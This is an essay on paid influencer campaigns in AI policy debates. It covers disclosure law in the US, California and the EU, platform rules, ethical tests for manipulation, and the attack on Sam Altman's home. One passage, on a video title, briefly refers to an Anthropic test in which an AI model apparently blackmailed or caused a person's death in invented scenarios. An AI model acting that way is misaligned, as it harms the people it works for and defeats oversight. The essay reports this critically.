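The FEC updated its rules in December 2023 but kept an exemption for creators. A creator's post needs a notice if a campaign pays Instagram to show it to more people, but not if the campaign pays the creator to publish it to the creator's own followers. Weintraub and Broussard (2023), in *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard*, wrote that they had voted for the update but thought the FEC had missed an opportunity. Campaigns now often pay marketing firms, which then pay creators, and only the firms' names appear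 in the campaigns' reports. The public therefore can't rely on those reports to learn which creators took money, although the FEC assumed in 2006 that it could.

These FEC rules are about elections, and a video about an AI bill need not mention a candidate. If a nonprofit pays for the video, election law usually doesn't apply. Federal lobbying law doesn't apply either, because it covers contacts with officials, not appeals to the public.

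In 2025, the right-wing influencer Dominick McGee criticised Barack Obama on X for opposing the budget bill that had earlier contained the freeze on state AI laws. McGee published the post hours before the House voted, and it got 1.3 million views. In January 2026, months after the bill became law, he launched a website that listed the post among his "successful ad examples" and revealed that he had been paid for it, the Miami Herald reported.

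### Following $5,000 from donor to viewer

Suppose a wealthy donor wants to build public pressure over an AI bill and is willing to spend $5,000 on a TikTok video, the price that marketing agencies offered creators on behalf of Build American AI. The sponsor's name can drop out at every step:

1. The donor gives the money to a nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.
2. The nonprofit hires a marketing agency. It usually doesn't have to report this payment to the FEC, because the video is about a bill.
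3. The marketing agency pays the creator's talent agency. Even a super PAC, which does report its spending, would have to name only the first firm it paid.
4. The creator signs a contract, which may forbid any mention of the payment.
5. The creator posts the video without a label, partly because TikTok bans paid political content and might remove it.
6. Other accounts copy the video. Even if the creator put a disclosure in the caption, the copies may not include it.

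During the 2024 election, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency for "digital consulting". According to Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025), the agency does not appear to publish the names of the creators it works with, so nobody can connect the money to particular posts. In 2025, a Democratic-aligned programme called Chorus offered creators $8,000 a month under contracts that barred them from revealing the arrangement.

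In June 2026, a marketing agency called Activate HQ offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, money to post about rising costs. Boyle asked who was paying and learned it was Majority Forward, a dark-money group with ties to Senate Democrats. The agency told her by email that "disclosure is not required" and that her videos would not mention the group. Boyle was put off. Majority Forward said the emails explained the FEC's rules, and it was probably right about what the rules allow.

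The Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, mapped the intermediaries that connect sponsors with political influencers in its 2026 report *Paid to Post*. In a summary, Linzer and colleagues describe new organisations that recruit political influencers and offer them to super PACs, parties and businesses. Marketing firms, talent agencies and online marketplaces also arrange deals. The centre's earlier report, summarised in the CADE Project's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*, found that intermediaries also help sponsors reach particular communities and sometimes coordinate the message.

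With so many firms involved, creators may not know whose money they are taking. In 2024, US prosecutors alleged that employees of Russian state media had sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which paid popular right-wing influencers who did not know the money's origin. A rule requiring creators to name their sponsor would not have helped viewers in that case unless someone had first told the creators who was funding them.

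### California's law and the Steyer campaign

California's *SB 678* (2023) requires creators to disclose when a campaign committee has paid them to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure, and committees must tell creators about this duty. But the law originally carried no penalties for failing to disclose. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission could only ask a court to order a creator to comply, which might take months.

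The law's first serious test was the billionaire Tom Steyer's 2026 campaign for governor. He spent more than $215 million of his own money and lost in the primary. His campaign paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each. One of them, Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has over 14 million TikTok followers and was a publicly announced adviser to the campaign, received $400,000.

Some of the creators followed the law. Shaka Smith, who posts about vegan food, began his endorsement by saying, "This is an ad, and honestly, I wish more political content said that first." According to Smith, the campaign had said a disclaimer was required (Austin, 2026, *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*). Others disclosed late. The campaign paid $25,000 to The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers. Semafor found that the account added a note six days after publishing a post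 promoting Steyer.

Maggie Reed's case closely resembles the hypothetical video. The campaign paid Reed's agency $5,000, and she posted a video after meeting Steyer. Reed alleges that nobody told her about the disclosure law and that she had signed an agreement not to reveal the payment. The campaign's spending report listed the money as digital advertising, under the agency's name. The campaign replied that it had paid only for the meeting and left Reed to decide whether to post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Influencer files complaint against Steyer campaign, alleging violations* (2026). If regulators accept that argument, any sponsor could avoid the law by paying creators to attend an event and hoping they post about it.

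Linzer and colleagues report that the commission investigated undisclosed posts and closed the case without fines. Infobae's *California estrena la primera ley con sanción real para influencers que ocultan* (2026) reported that a second investigation was still open in September. The law had no fines for missing labels, so the lack of fines is poor evidence that the posts were legal.

California's rules helped reporters much more than viewers. Campaigns there must also name the subcontractors their vendors pay, which federal campaigns don't have to do. This let The New York Times trace $21,500 from Steyer's campaign through three firms to Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer. But someone who watched an unlabelled video in May would have had to search campaign records to find out about the payment.

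In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1130, which adds fines of up to $5,000 per violation and allows prosecutors to bring misdemeanour charges from 1 January 2027. Creators and committees will share liability for the fines, and committees' reports will have to identify payments for posts, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Liability For Undisclosed Paid Political Influencers* (2026).

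The new law still covers only candidates and ballot measures. A campaign committee's paid post about a local vote on a data centre would need a label, but a paid post asking Californians to write to their senators about preemption would not. Few other states have such a rule. Austin counted only one other, Texas, while The New York Times counted four states in total and noted that their rules don't apply to federal races.

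### Platform bans

TikTok goes further than the law by banning paid political content. The ban can discourage creators from disclosing that they were paid, because labeling a video as paid political content gives TikTok a reason to remove it, and a hidden payment may go unnoticed.

Katie Porter, another candidate for governor of California, paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500. One of them, Sander Jennings, said he and the campaign had agreed to disclose his payment in the comments so that TikTok would not take the post down. The New York Times found seven posts by Porter's influencers whose disclosures ended up in a hidden section for comments TikTok flagged as potentially offensive. Jennings did not know why. His disclosure was meant to satisfy California law without alerting TikTok, but ordinary viewers were unlikely to see it.

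In 2021, the Mozilla Foundation found that TikTok did not actively enforce its rule requiring creators to disclose paid partnerships. Other platforms' rules differ and change often. The CADE Project reports that some creators avoid the platforms' own disclosure tools because using them can trigger automatic enforcement against political advertisements. These creators may use a hashtag instead, which followers can read but researchers find harder to count.

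### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. This coverage of legislation is the main difference from California's law, and it is important for AI policy. For example, if a nonprofit paid a creator in France for a video about changing the EU's AI law, the video would need a label naming the sponsor.

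Non-binding European Commission guidelines from 2024 asked the largest platforms to let influencers declare political advertising and its sponsor, and to label it clearly for viewers. Reich (2025), in *Undue Influence(rs)*, published before the EU's political advertising regulation took full effect, found that the major platforms had done little about paid political posts by influencers. Google had already announced that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Reich warned that this might push sponsors towards secret payments to creators, which are harder to trace than advertisements bought from a platform.

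Britain's Elections Act 2022 requires paid online material to name its promoter if it is intended to influence support for a party, candidate or elected politician, or the result of a referendum. A general video about AI policy would usually fall outside this rule. However, the UK's advertising code, which exempts election advertising, can cover advertising for a cause and requires advertisements to be recognisable as such. A nonprofit's paid video about AI could therefore need a label, at least if the nonprofit controlled its content. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, can't impose fines and relies largely on bad publicity.

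### What disclosure does to viewers

In July 2026, the Rainey Center, a US think tank, surveyed 1,017 registered voters about paid creators. The results, reported in *Young voters get their politics from creators* (2026), suggest that disclosure would not make paying creators to promote candidates popular. When asked whether campaigns should be allowed to do this if they disclose the payments, 48% said no, 18% said yes and 17% said only for some types of content.

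| If a creator discloses that a campaign paid for a political post | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Less likely to trust the creator | 47% |
| No difference | 29% |
| More likely to trust the creator | 11% |
| Not sure | 13% |

If these answers predict behaviour, a sponsor that voluntarily discloses its payments will be at a disadvantage to one that hides them. This is a good argument for requiring both sides of the AI debate to disclose their payments.

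The answers may not predict behaviour well, though. The survey was about campaigns and candidates, and voters might feel differently about a charity that sponsors a science video. People are also poor judges of what persuades them. Only 13% of those surveyed said that a creator they followed for non-political content had ever changed their mind on a political or social issue, yet Chmel and colleagues found that such creators did shift opinions. Smith said only a few of his followers objected to his labelled posts for Steyer.

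Research on commercial advertising suggests that readers often miss the labels on paid articles, and that those who notice them tend to think less of the article. The effect is less clear when a creator whom viewers already trust labels a short political video. An AI group could test this by randomly assigning viewers to see the same video with or without the group's name, then asking what they remembered and believed.

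Labels also show only that someone paid for the content. Paige Dunmeyer, a paid creator who lives in Missouri, posted dozens of videos supporting Steyer in California. In later videos, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. Viewers would not have learned from a paid-content label on the Michigan videos that she lived in another state.

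### Proposed remedies

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election rules, petitioned the FEC in October 2025 to require a notice on political posts that creators are paid to make or promote. The FEC could adopt such a rule without waiting for Congress, but the petition relies on federal election law, so the rule would do little about nonprofits' policy videos.

Representative Mark Takano's *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026), or PAID Act, would require a clear notice whenever a political committee pays for someone's online post. The bill's text doesn't limit this to posts about candidates, so a super PAC such as Leading the Future would have to put its name on a paid video about AI policy. The requirement wouldn't apply to nonprofits such as Build American AI or ControlAI, but Takano told NOTUS that he hoped to address nonprofits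 in an amended version or a separate bill.

The bill's other weakness is payments made through intermediaries. The committee has to explain the rule to whoever receives its money, but if that is a marketing agency, the creator may never hear about it. Takano has acknowledged that campaigns could hide payments by routing them through layers of vendors. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a Senate version in July, but it had not reached a vote by late September, and both bills will expire with this Congress in January 2027.

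Rynn Reed, the founder of Creator Congress, which organises influencers interested in politics, introduced a code of conduct in July 2026. It would require creators to disclose when they are paid, whether or not the law requires it. The duty falls on the creator, so it applies whether the sponsor is a campaign, a nonprofit or a company. But the code is voluntary, so creators who want to hide payments can decline to join.

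These approaches would treat the $5,000 video about an AI bill very differently:

| Rule or proposal | Label needed if a super PAC paid? | Label needed if a nonprofit paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal rules | No | No |
| California's law | No | No |
| Campaign Legal Center's petition | Probably | Probably only if the video also urged a vote for or against a candidate |
| PAID Act | Yes | No |
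| Creator Congress code | Yes, for members | Yes, for members |
| EU regulation, for a video about an EU law | Yes | Yes |

In *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, Weber (2026) proposes that the FEC also count gifts, perks and special access as payment, as the FTC does for product endorsements. For AI groups, this could cover the free month of housing at the Berkeley bootcamp. It would reveal more hidden influence, but creators would have to decide which of the many professional favours they receive were worth declaring.

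### Free speech and small creators

Some opponents think the government should not regulate paid creators. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chair, argued in 2024 that political speech deserves more First Amendment protection than commercial speech, according to The Nightly's *The new dark money*. On this view, the comparison with toothpaste supports the exemption, because the Constitution gives the government more freedom to regulate toothpaste advertisements than political messages. Cooksey also thought regulating influencers would be impractical and lead the FEC to micromanage campaigns.

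Weintraub and Broussard reply that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure rules because voters have a right to know who funds political messages. Those decisions support the Campaign Legal Center's petition more than they would support a rule for videos about policy. In 1995, the court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets in the case of a woman who had opposed a school tax. But she was spending her own money, and a creator who takes $5,000 to repeat someone else's message has a weaker claim to anonymity.

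Dustin Torreverde, a creator in Southern California, told Austin that influencers should be transparent, but that people with small audiences would struggle if they had to hire lawyers. The same concern applies to AI campaigns, since many of the creators they train are beginners.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden by making the sponsor primarily responsible, since the sponsor knows who is paying and can afford legal advice. Voters seem to lean the same way. When the Rainey Center asked who should be mainly responsible for telling them about paid political content, 29% chose the campaign and 16% the influencer. AI groups can require disclosure from the creators they pay without waiting for a law, as the Future of Life Institute already does.

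## When a coordinated influence campaign is ethical

Recruiting creators and prompting people to write to lawmakers are ordinary democratic activities. Trade unions, churches and business associations organise people who agree with them. If nobody did, policy would be left to those who already have officials' attention, as AI companies do in Britain.

People also can't judge or act on a warning they have never heard, whether or not it is right. Miotti and colleagues blame the public's lack of awareness of extinction risk on experts who worry in private and say little in public.

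Most voters will never read an AI bill or a technical paper, so they rely on people they trust to do it for them. A good science presenter can tell a solid finding from a weak one better than most viewers can. Linzer and colleagues say creators can also amplify voices that politics has traditionally excluded. But these benefits depend on creators using their own judgement. If a sponsor supplied the conclusion and hid its role, viewers may be trusting a judgement the creator never made.

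### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily find out. Deception does this by planting a false belief, but someone can also manipulate without lying, for example by timing an advertisement to reach teenagers when they feel insecure. People usually know when they are being coerced, whereas people who discover they were manipulated feel played.

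The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but which most people would call manipulative. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Others define it as trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention on something that hardly matters to the decision.

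Keith Dowding, a political theorist, thinks persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share themselves. Michael Klenk thinks people can manipulate others through carelessness, by ignoring whether their methods give the audience any real reason to agree.

Astroturfing counts as deception even if every sentence in a letter is true, because the legislator who reads it forms a false belief about where it came from.

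*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. A viewer who doesn't know who paid for a video may still think carefully about AI policy and reach a view they would stand by, but the sponsor has withheld information that the viewer could have used.

Since philosophers don't agree on a definition, Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of a campaign that people object to and asking whether that feature is wrong. The five tests below take this approach.

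### Five tests

**Would the campaign survive full publicity?** A campaign relies on concealment if it would collapse once the audience learned who paid, what the sponsor asked for and why it chose this creator. Fang's *Is your favorite influencer's opinion bought and sold?* describes conservative influencers who posted near-identical messages opposing a ban on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. After a reporter pointed out the similarity and alleged that they had been offered money, posts came down and at least one influencer apologised. An honest campaign may also lose some trust when it names its sponsor, because the sponsor's interests are relevant. A campaign fails this test only if it hides the sponsor to avoid that loss.

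**Are the campaign's claims accurate, and does it state its uncertainty?** Patients seem more willing to have an operation when a doctor mentions its 90% survival rate than its 10% death rate, though the two figures are equivalent. A campaign can likewise mislead people with carefully chosen facts. Even a short video that can't include every qualification can mention that experts disagree.

**Does the creator believe the message?** A creator's followers assume they are hearing the creator's own opinion, whereas everyone in court knows that a lawyer's job can include arguing for a client the lawyer doubts. Payment doesn't prove that the opinion is insincere, since the sponsor may only have paid for the time it took to make the video. The opinion is sincere if the creator would have said the same thing had a friend asked.

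**People who write to lawmakers should understand what they are asking for.** A legislator treats a letter as evidence of what a constituent wants, so if the constituent misunderstood the request, the campaign has misled them both. Supporters don't need technical knowledge, but if the legislator's office called them, they should be able to say what they want the law to do.

**Would the campaigners accept the same methods from their opponents?** People easily excuse their own side's tactics because they believe in the cause. Imagining the other side using the same tactics removes that excuse. A television advertisement can pass this test even if the other side can't afford one, because the test is about methods rather than budgets.

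### Four cases

The cases are ControlAI's disclosed sponsorship of a SciShow episode, the Frame Fellowship's 60% quota for AI content, the unlabelled posts for which Urban Legend's creators were apparently paid per click, and Drew Spartz's change of "blackmail" to "murder" in a video title.

| Test | SciShow episode | Fellowship quota | Unlabelled posts | "Murder" title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives publicity | Yes | Yes, if fellows tell their followers | No | Yes |
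| Accurate, with uncertainty stated | Partly | Depends on the video | Varies, but the payment rewards exaggeration | Doubtful |
| Creator believes it | Partly | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Letter-writers understand the request | Depends on ControlAI's website | Depends on the video | Depends on the linked page | Doesn't apply |
| Acceptable from opponents | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |

SciShow easily passes the publicity test because it told viewers about the sponsor. Its results on the other tests are mixed because Hank Green reportedly left the word "extinction" out of the 2023 statement he read aloud. The omission may have let him avoid endorsing something he doubted, but it also hid the signatories' main concern, which was why ControlAI wanted viewers to act. Green could have read the whole statement and then said he had doubts, which would have been more accurate and just as sincere,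 and would have let viewers understand the cause before they clicked.

The fellowship's quota sets a subject but not a conclusion, much as a newspaper assigns a reporter to cover health. A fellow could in principle have spent eight weeks arguing that fears of extinction are far-fetched, but this was unlikely because people in AI safety helped choose and coach the fellows. Followers who suddenly see a book reviewer posting mostly about AI should be told why. The quota may also make posts less sincere, because a creator who has run out of things to say about AI still has to post. Frame's supporters should consider how they would feel if Leading the Future ran an identical programme.

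The unlabelled posts are the hardest to defend. Some of the creators probably agreed with what they shared, but their followers could not tell. Paying per click rewards a misleading post as much as an honest one that attracts the same number of readers, which encourages the carelessness Klenk describes. A label would end the secrecy but leave that incentive in place. Hidden payments also hurt creators who take no money. Linzer and colleagues report that commenters now regularly accuse creators of being paid for unsponsored posts.

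Spartz has explained his title openly, but someone who scrolled past the video might have concluded that an AI had killed a real person, when the experiment used invented situations. Adding "in a test" would have prevented that. AI safety supporters would rightly object if an industry channel described a promising study in mice as "AI cures cancer". Spartz's defenders could reply that every video needs a title, and that "murder" came from Anthropic's own paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of "nudges", subtle changes to how people see their options. Someone on a packed train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle them to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Spartz likewise had to choose some title, but he is still responsible for the one he chose.

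### Whether the stakes justify exaggeration

Most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Marcia Baron has defended the view that manipulation is usually wrong, but that the need to prevent a great harm can outweigh the wrong if no less wrongful method is available. Human extinction would be far worse than any bombing, so some campaigners might conclude that they are allowed to exaggerate.

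A simple calculation can make a misleading video seem trivial compared with the lives it might save. Suppose a law would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and exaggeration would raise the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, the exaggeration would save 80,000 lives on average.

But the same arithmetic applies if the exaggeration backfires. If people discover it and the law's chance of passing falls by one in a thousand, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. Both numbers are large because the danger is large, and they don't show whether the exaggeration is more likely to help or backfire.

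Exaggeration will probably backfire. An international ban would need public support for many years, which gives opponents time to find false claims. If they do, legislators may stop trusting both the campaign and honest groups.

The interrogator also knows that the bomb exists, while the public is still trying to work out how great the danger from AI is, and exaggeration makes that harder. Someone on the other side who thinks China would dominate the world if it won the AI race could use the same argument to defend Build American AI's script.

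ControlAI's stated rule is "Just tell the truth!" Miotti and colleagues offer it to people in AI safety who assume the public would never understand extinction risk without a sophisticated persuasion scheme. If honesty works as well as they think, campaigners have a less wrongful method than exaggeration, so Baron's view would not excuse exaggerating. Miotti and colleagues also reject deliberately confusing people, for example by mentioning only the benefits of one's own proposal and only the drawbacks of an opponent's.

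ControlAI doesn't always meet this standard. Miotti and colleagues write that experts can truly form a consensus on only one way to avoid extinction, which is not building superintelligence. Taken literally, this is about which solution experts could agree would work. Many readers will think it means that experts agree a ban is needed, but experts don't agree on that. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) similarly cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the view that concern about advanced AI is the consensus among the field's foremost experts, but whether that is true depends heavily on who counts as foremost.

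Telling the truth also rules out playing down a danger, which misleads people as much as exaggerating it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Miotti and colleagues, a US senator later asked whether Altman had meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about employment without correcting the senator.

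### Fear that may be warranted

A message can frighten people without manipulating them. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are meant to frighten smokers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't consider them obviously manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. Smoking is dangerous, so the fear is appropriate.

Frightening videos about extinction from AI are harder to judge because experts disagree about how likely extinction is. Even very frightening videos may be appropriate if the chance is one in ten, but most of them are not if it is one in a million. Some philosophers think people manipulate only if they try to cause a fear that they themselves consider unjustified, so a sincere campaigner isn't manipulating anyone, even if they turn out to be wrong. Others think it depends on whether the fear really is unjustified, in which case a campaigner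 could manipulate people without knowing it.

Campaigners can't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they can help viewers decide how afraid to be. If they simply tell viewers they will be dead by 2030, viewers have no way to judge the risk. Campaigners could instead mention that many AI researchers take the risk seriously and that other experts consider it far-fetched. Many viewers would still be frightened, and reasonably so.

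Under Dowding's condition, persuaders should share the emotions they appeal to. Build American AI's script about China had creators express alarm, which would be honest only for those who felt it.

AI company leaders have frightened people too. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Such predictions may help justify the companies' high valuations, so people who hear them have the same reason to question the speaker's motives as viewers of a sponsored video.

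Campaigns can also raise unjustified hope. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has mocked people who promise that AI will let everyone live by the beach and paint watercolours. Promising this without evidence is no more honest than predicting doom without it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. He was allegedly carrying a document that discussed the danger AI posed to humanity and listed the names and addresses of AI executives. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

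Three days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

Altman first pointed to an "incendiary" article about him, writing hours after the attack on his home that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". The article was a New Yorker investigation of how he did business, based on more than 100 interviews. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls the implied link between the article and the attack unsubstantiated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also urged the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

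Lehane then told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences. The Philadelphia Inquirer summarised this as blaming "doomers" for the attack. The longer quotations in Angelo's article show that Lehane criticised extreme optimists too, though he accused the doomers of having a very dark view of humanity.

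Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as doomers and suggesting they shouldn't express their concerns. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe said reading Lehane's full remarks had changed his impression.

A second reply was that AI executives had used the same language. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. This makes it hard for him to object when others repeat the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is harmless, because executives' words could also contribute to violence.

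AI safety groups condemned the attack and described their contact with the suspect. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI, a separate group, said he had asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting when the answer was yes. Stop AI also said it had removed its co-founders the previous year after they made provocative statements about violence.

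PauseAI argues that organised groups make violence less likely by giving frightened people something peaceful to do. That is plausible, but the suspect had found two such groups, and neither prevented the attack he is accused of.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* raises the harder question of why people who believe AI threatens everyone should limit themselves to petitions and opinion articles. The question deserves an answer, even though the article is a partisan attack. It also counts a shooting near Altman's home as a second attempt to target him, two days after the first, although OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with him.

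In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky says he wants a treaty that would put the chips used for advanced AI under international supervision. He accepts that governments would have to back the treaty with force, but this force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Companies would know the rules and could avoid the force by obeying them. An attack on one executive can't be avoided this way, and it wouldn't stop other companies from building the same technology.

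Zvi Mowshowitz, who also fears extinction, adds in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked. Campaigners need to be able to say this too. Anyone who has used the size of the danger to excuse exaggeration will find it harder to explain why the same danger doesn't excuse an attack.

The evidence on whether violence helps a cause is mixed. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that outbursts by radicals can make a movement's moderates more credible. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of laboratory experiments. In those experiments, reading about nonviolent protests raised support for the protesters' cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent ones had no clear effect. Another commenter objects that such experiments can't measure whether violence works by intimidating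 people.

Nobody has shown that strong language caused this attack, and whether it shares the blame depends partly on whether it did. As Mowshowitz notes, the rhetoric on PauseAI's server may have influenced the suspect, or he may have joined because he already held such views. His mental health may also explain much of what happened.

Speakers still have a duty to consider how people might react, and Mowshowitz writes that telling the truth as you see it is "not a full free pass". He wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that developers brought violence on themselves, even if they think it's accurate. This standard is about right. The warning that AI might kill everyone is about a technology, and the public needs to hear it if it might be true. Calling a developer a murderer doesn't help anyone understand the danger, and it gives an unstable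 listener a target. The same restraint applies to the industry's side. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

### Whether money on both sides polarises the subject

Merve Hickok argues that money on both sides has polarised policymakers, and the way the two sides talk about each other supports her argument. A legislator who hears enough about "doomers" and "Big Tech" may start judging a bill by who supports it.

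The public is less divided than the campaigners, since majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast. Money may therefore have polarised officials and organised groups more than voters. The effect of the money is also hard to separate from the disagreement that attracted it. AI companies and supporters of a ban want incompatible things and would be in conflict even without advertising.

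Avoiding conflict also has drawbacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose rules that would hurt those companies. A campaigner who believes a ban is necessary shouldn't hide that belief to avoid conflict.

Campaigners can reduce polarisation without changing their demands if they criticise positions instead of motives. Mowshowitz urges both sides to accept that most of their opponents mean what they say. Campaigners should also keep their descriptions of opponents up to date. In April, Platformer accused OpenAI of fighting regulation at every turn, citing its lobbying against California's SB 1047 and its efforts to weaken the EU's AI law. By September, Lehane was calling for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to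 act* (Lehane, 2026). Critics can reasonably ask whether OpenAI's lobbying now matches its words, but it would be inaccurate to tell viewers that the company opposes all regulation.

### Whether the weaker side may follow looser rules

Each side presents itself as the underdog. AI safety groups point to the wealth of AI companies, and David Sacks points to the wealthy donors behind AI safety. Fundraising and spending figures for the midterms give both claims some support. If the poorer side could follow looser rules, both sides would claim to qualify.

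Wealth brings advantages that disclosure can't remove. Miotti and colleagues think the average person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, and that much repetition is expensive. Large companies can also afford legal tactics that would strain a small nonprofit. Platformer reports that OpenAI had a subpoena delivered to the home of a nonprofit advocate for California's SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing such groups.

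A poorer group can fairly respond with cheap methods such as protests, volunteers and attention-grabbing stunts. Regulators could also give it simpler paperwork. But if it hides a payment or exaggerates a danger, it deceives viewers, who did nothing to create the funding gap.

ControlAI has less reason than most groups to ask for an exemption from honesty, because it thinks it could win cheaply by telling the truth. Miotti and colleagues think that $50 million a year, at most a tenth of what other major political campaigns cost, would give it about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence.
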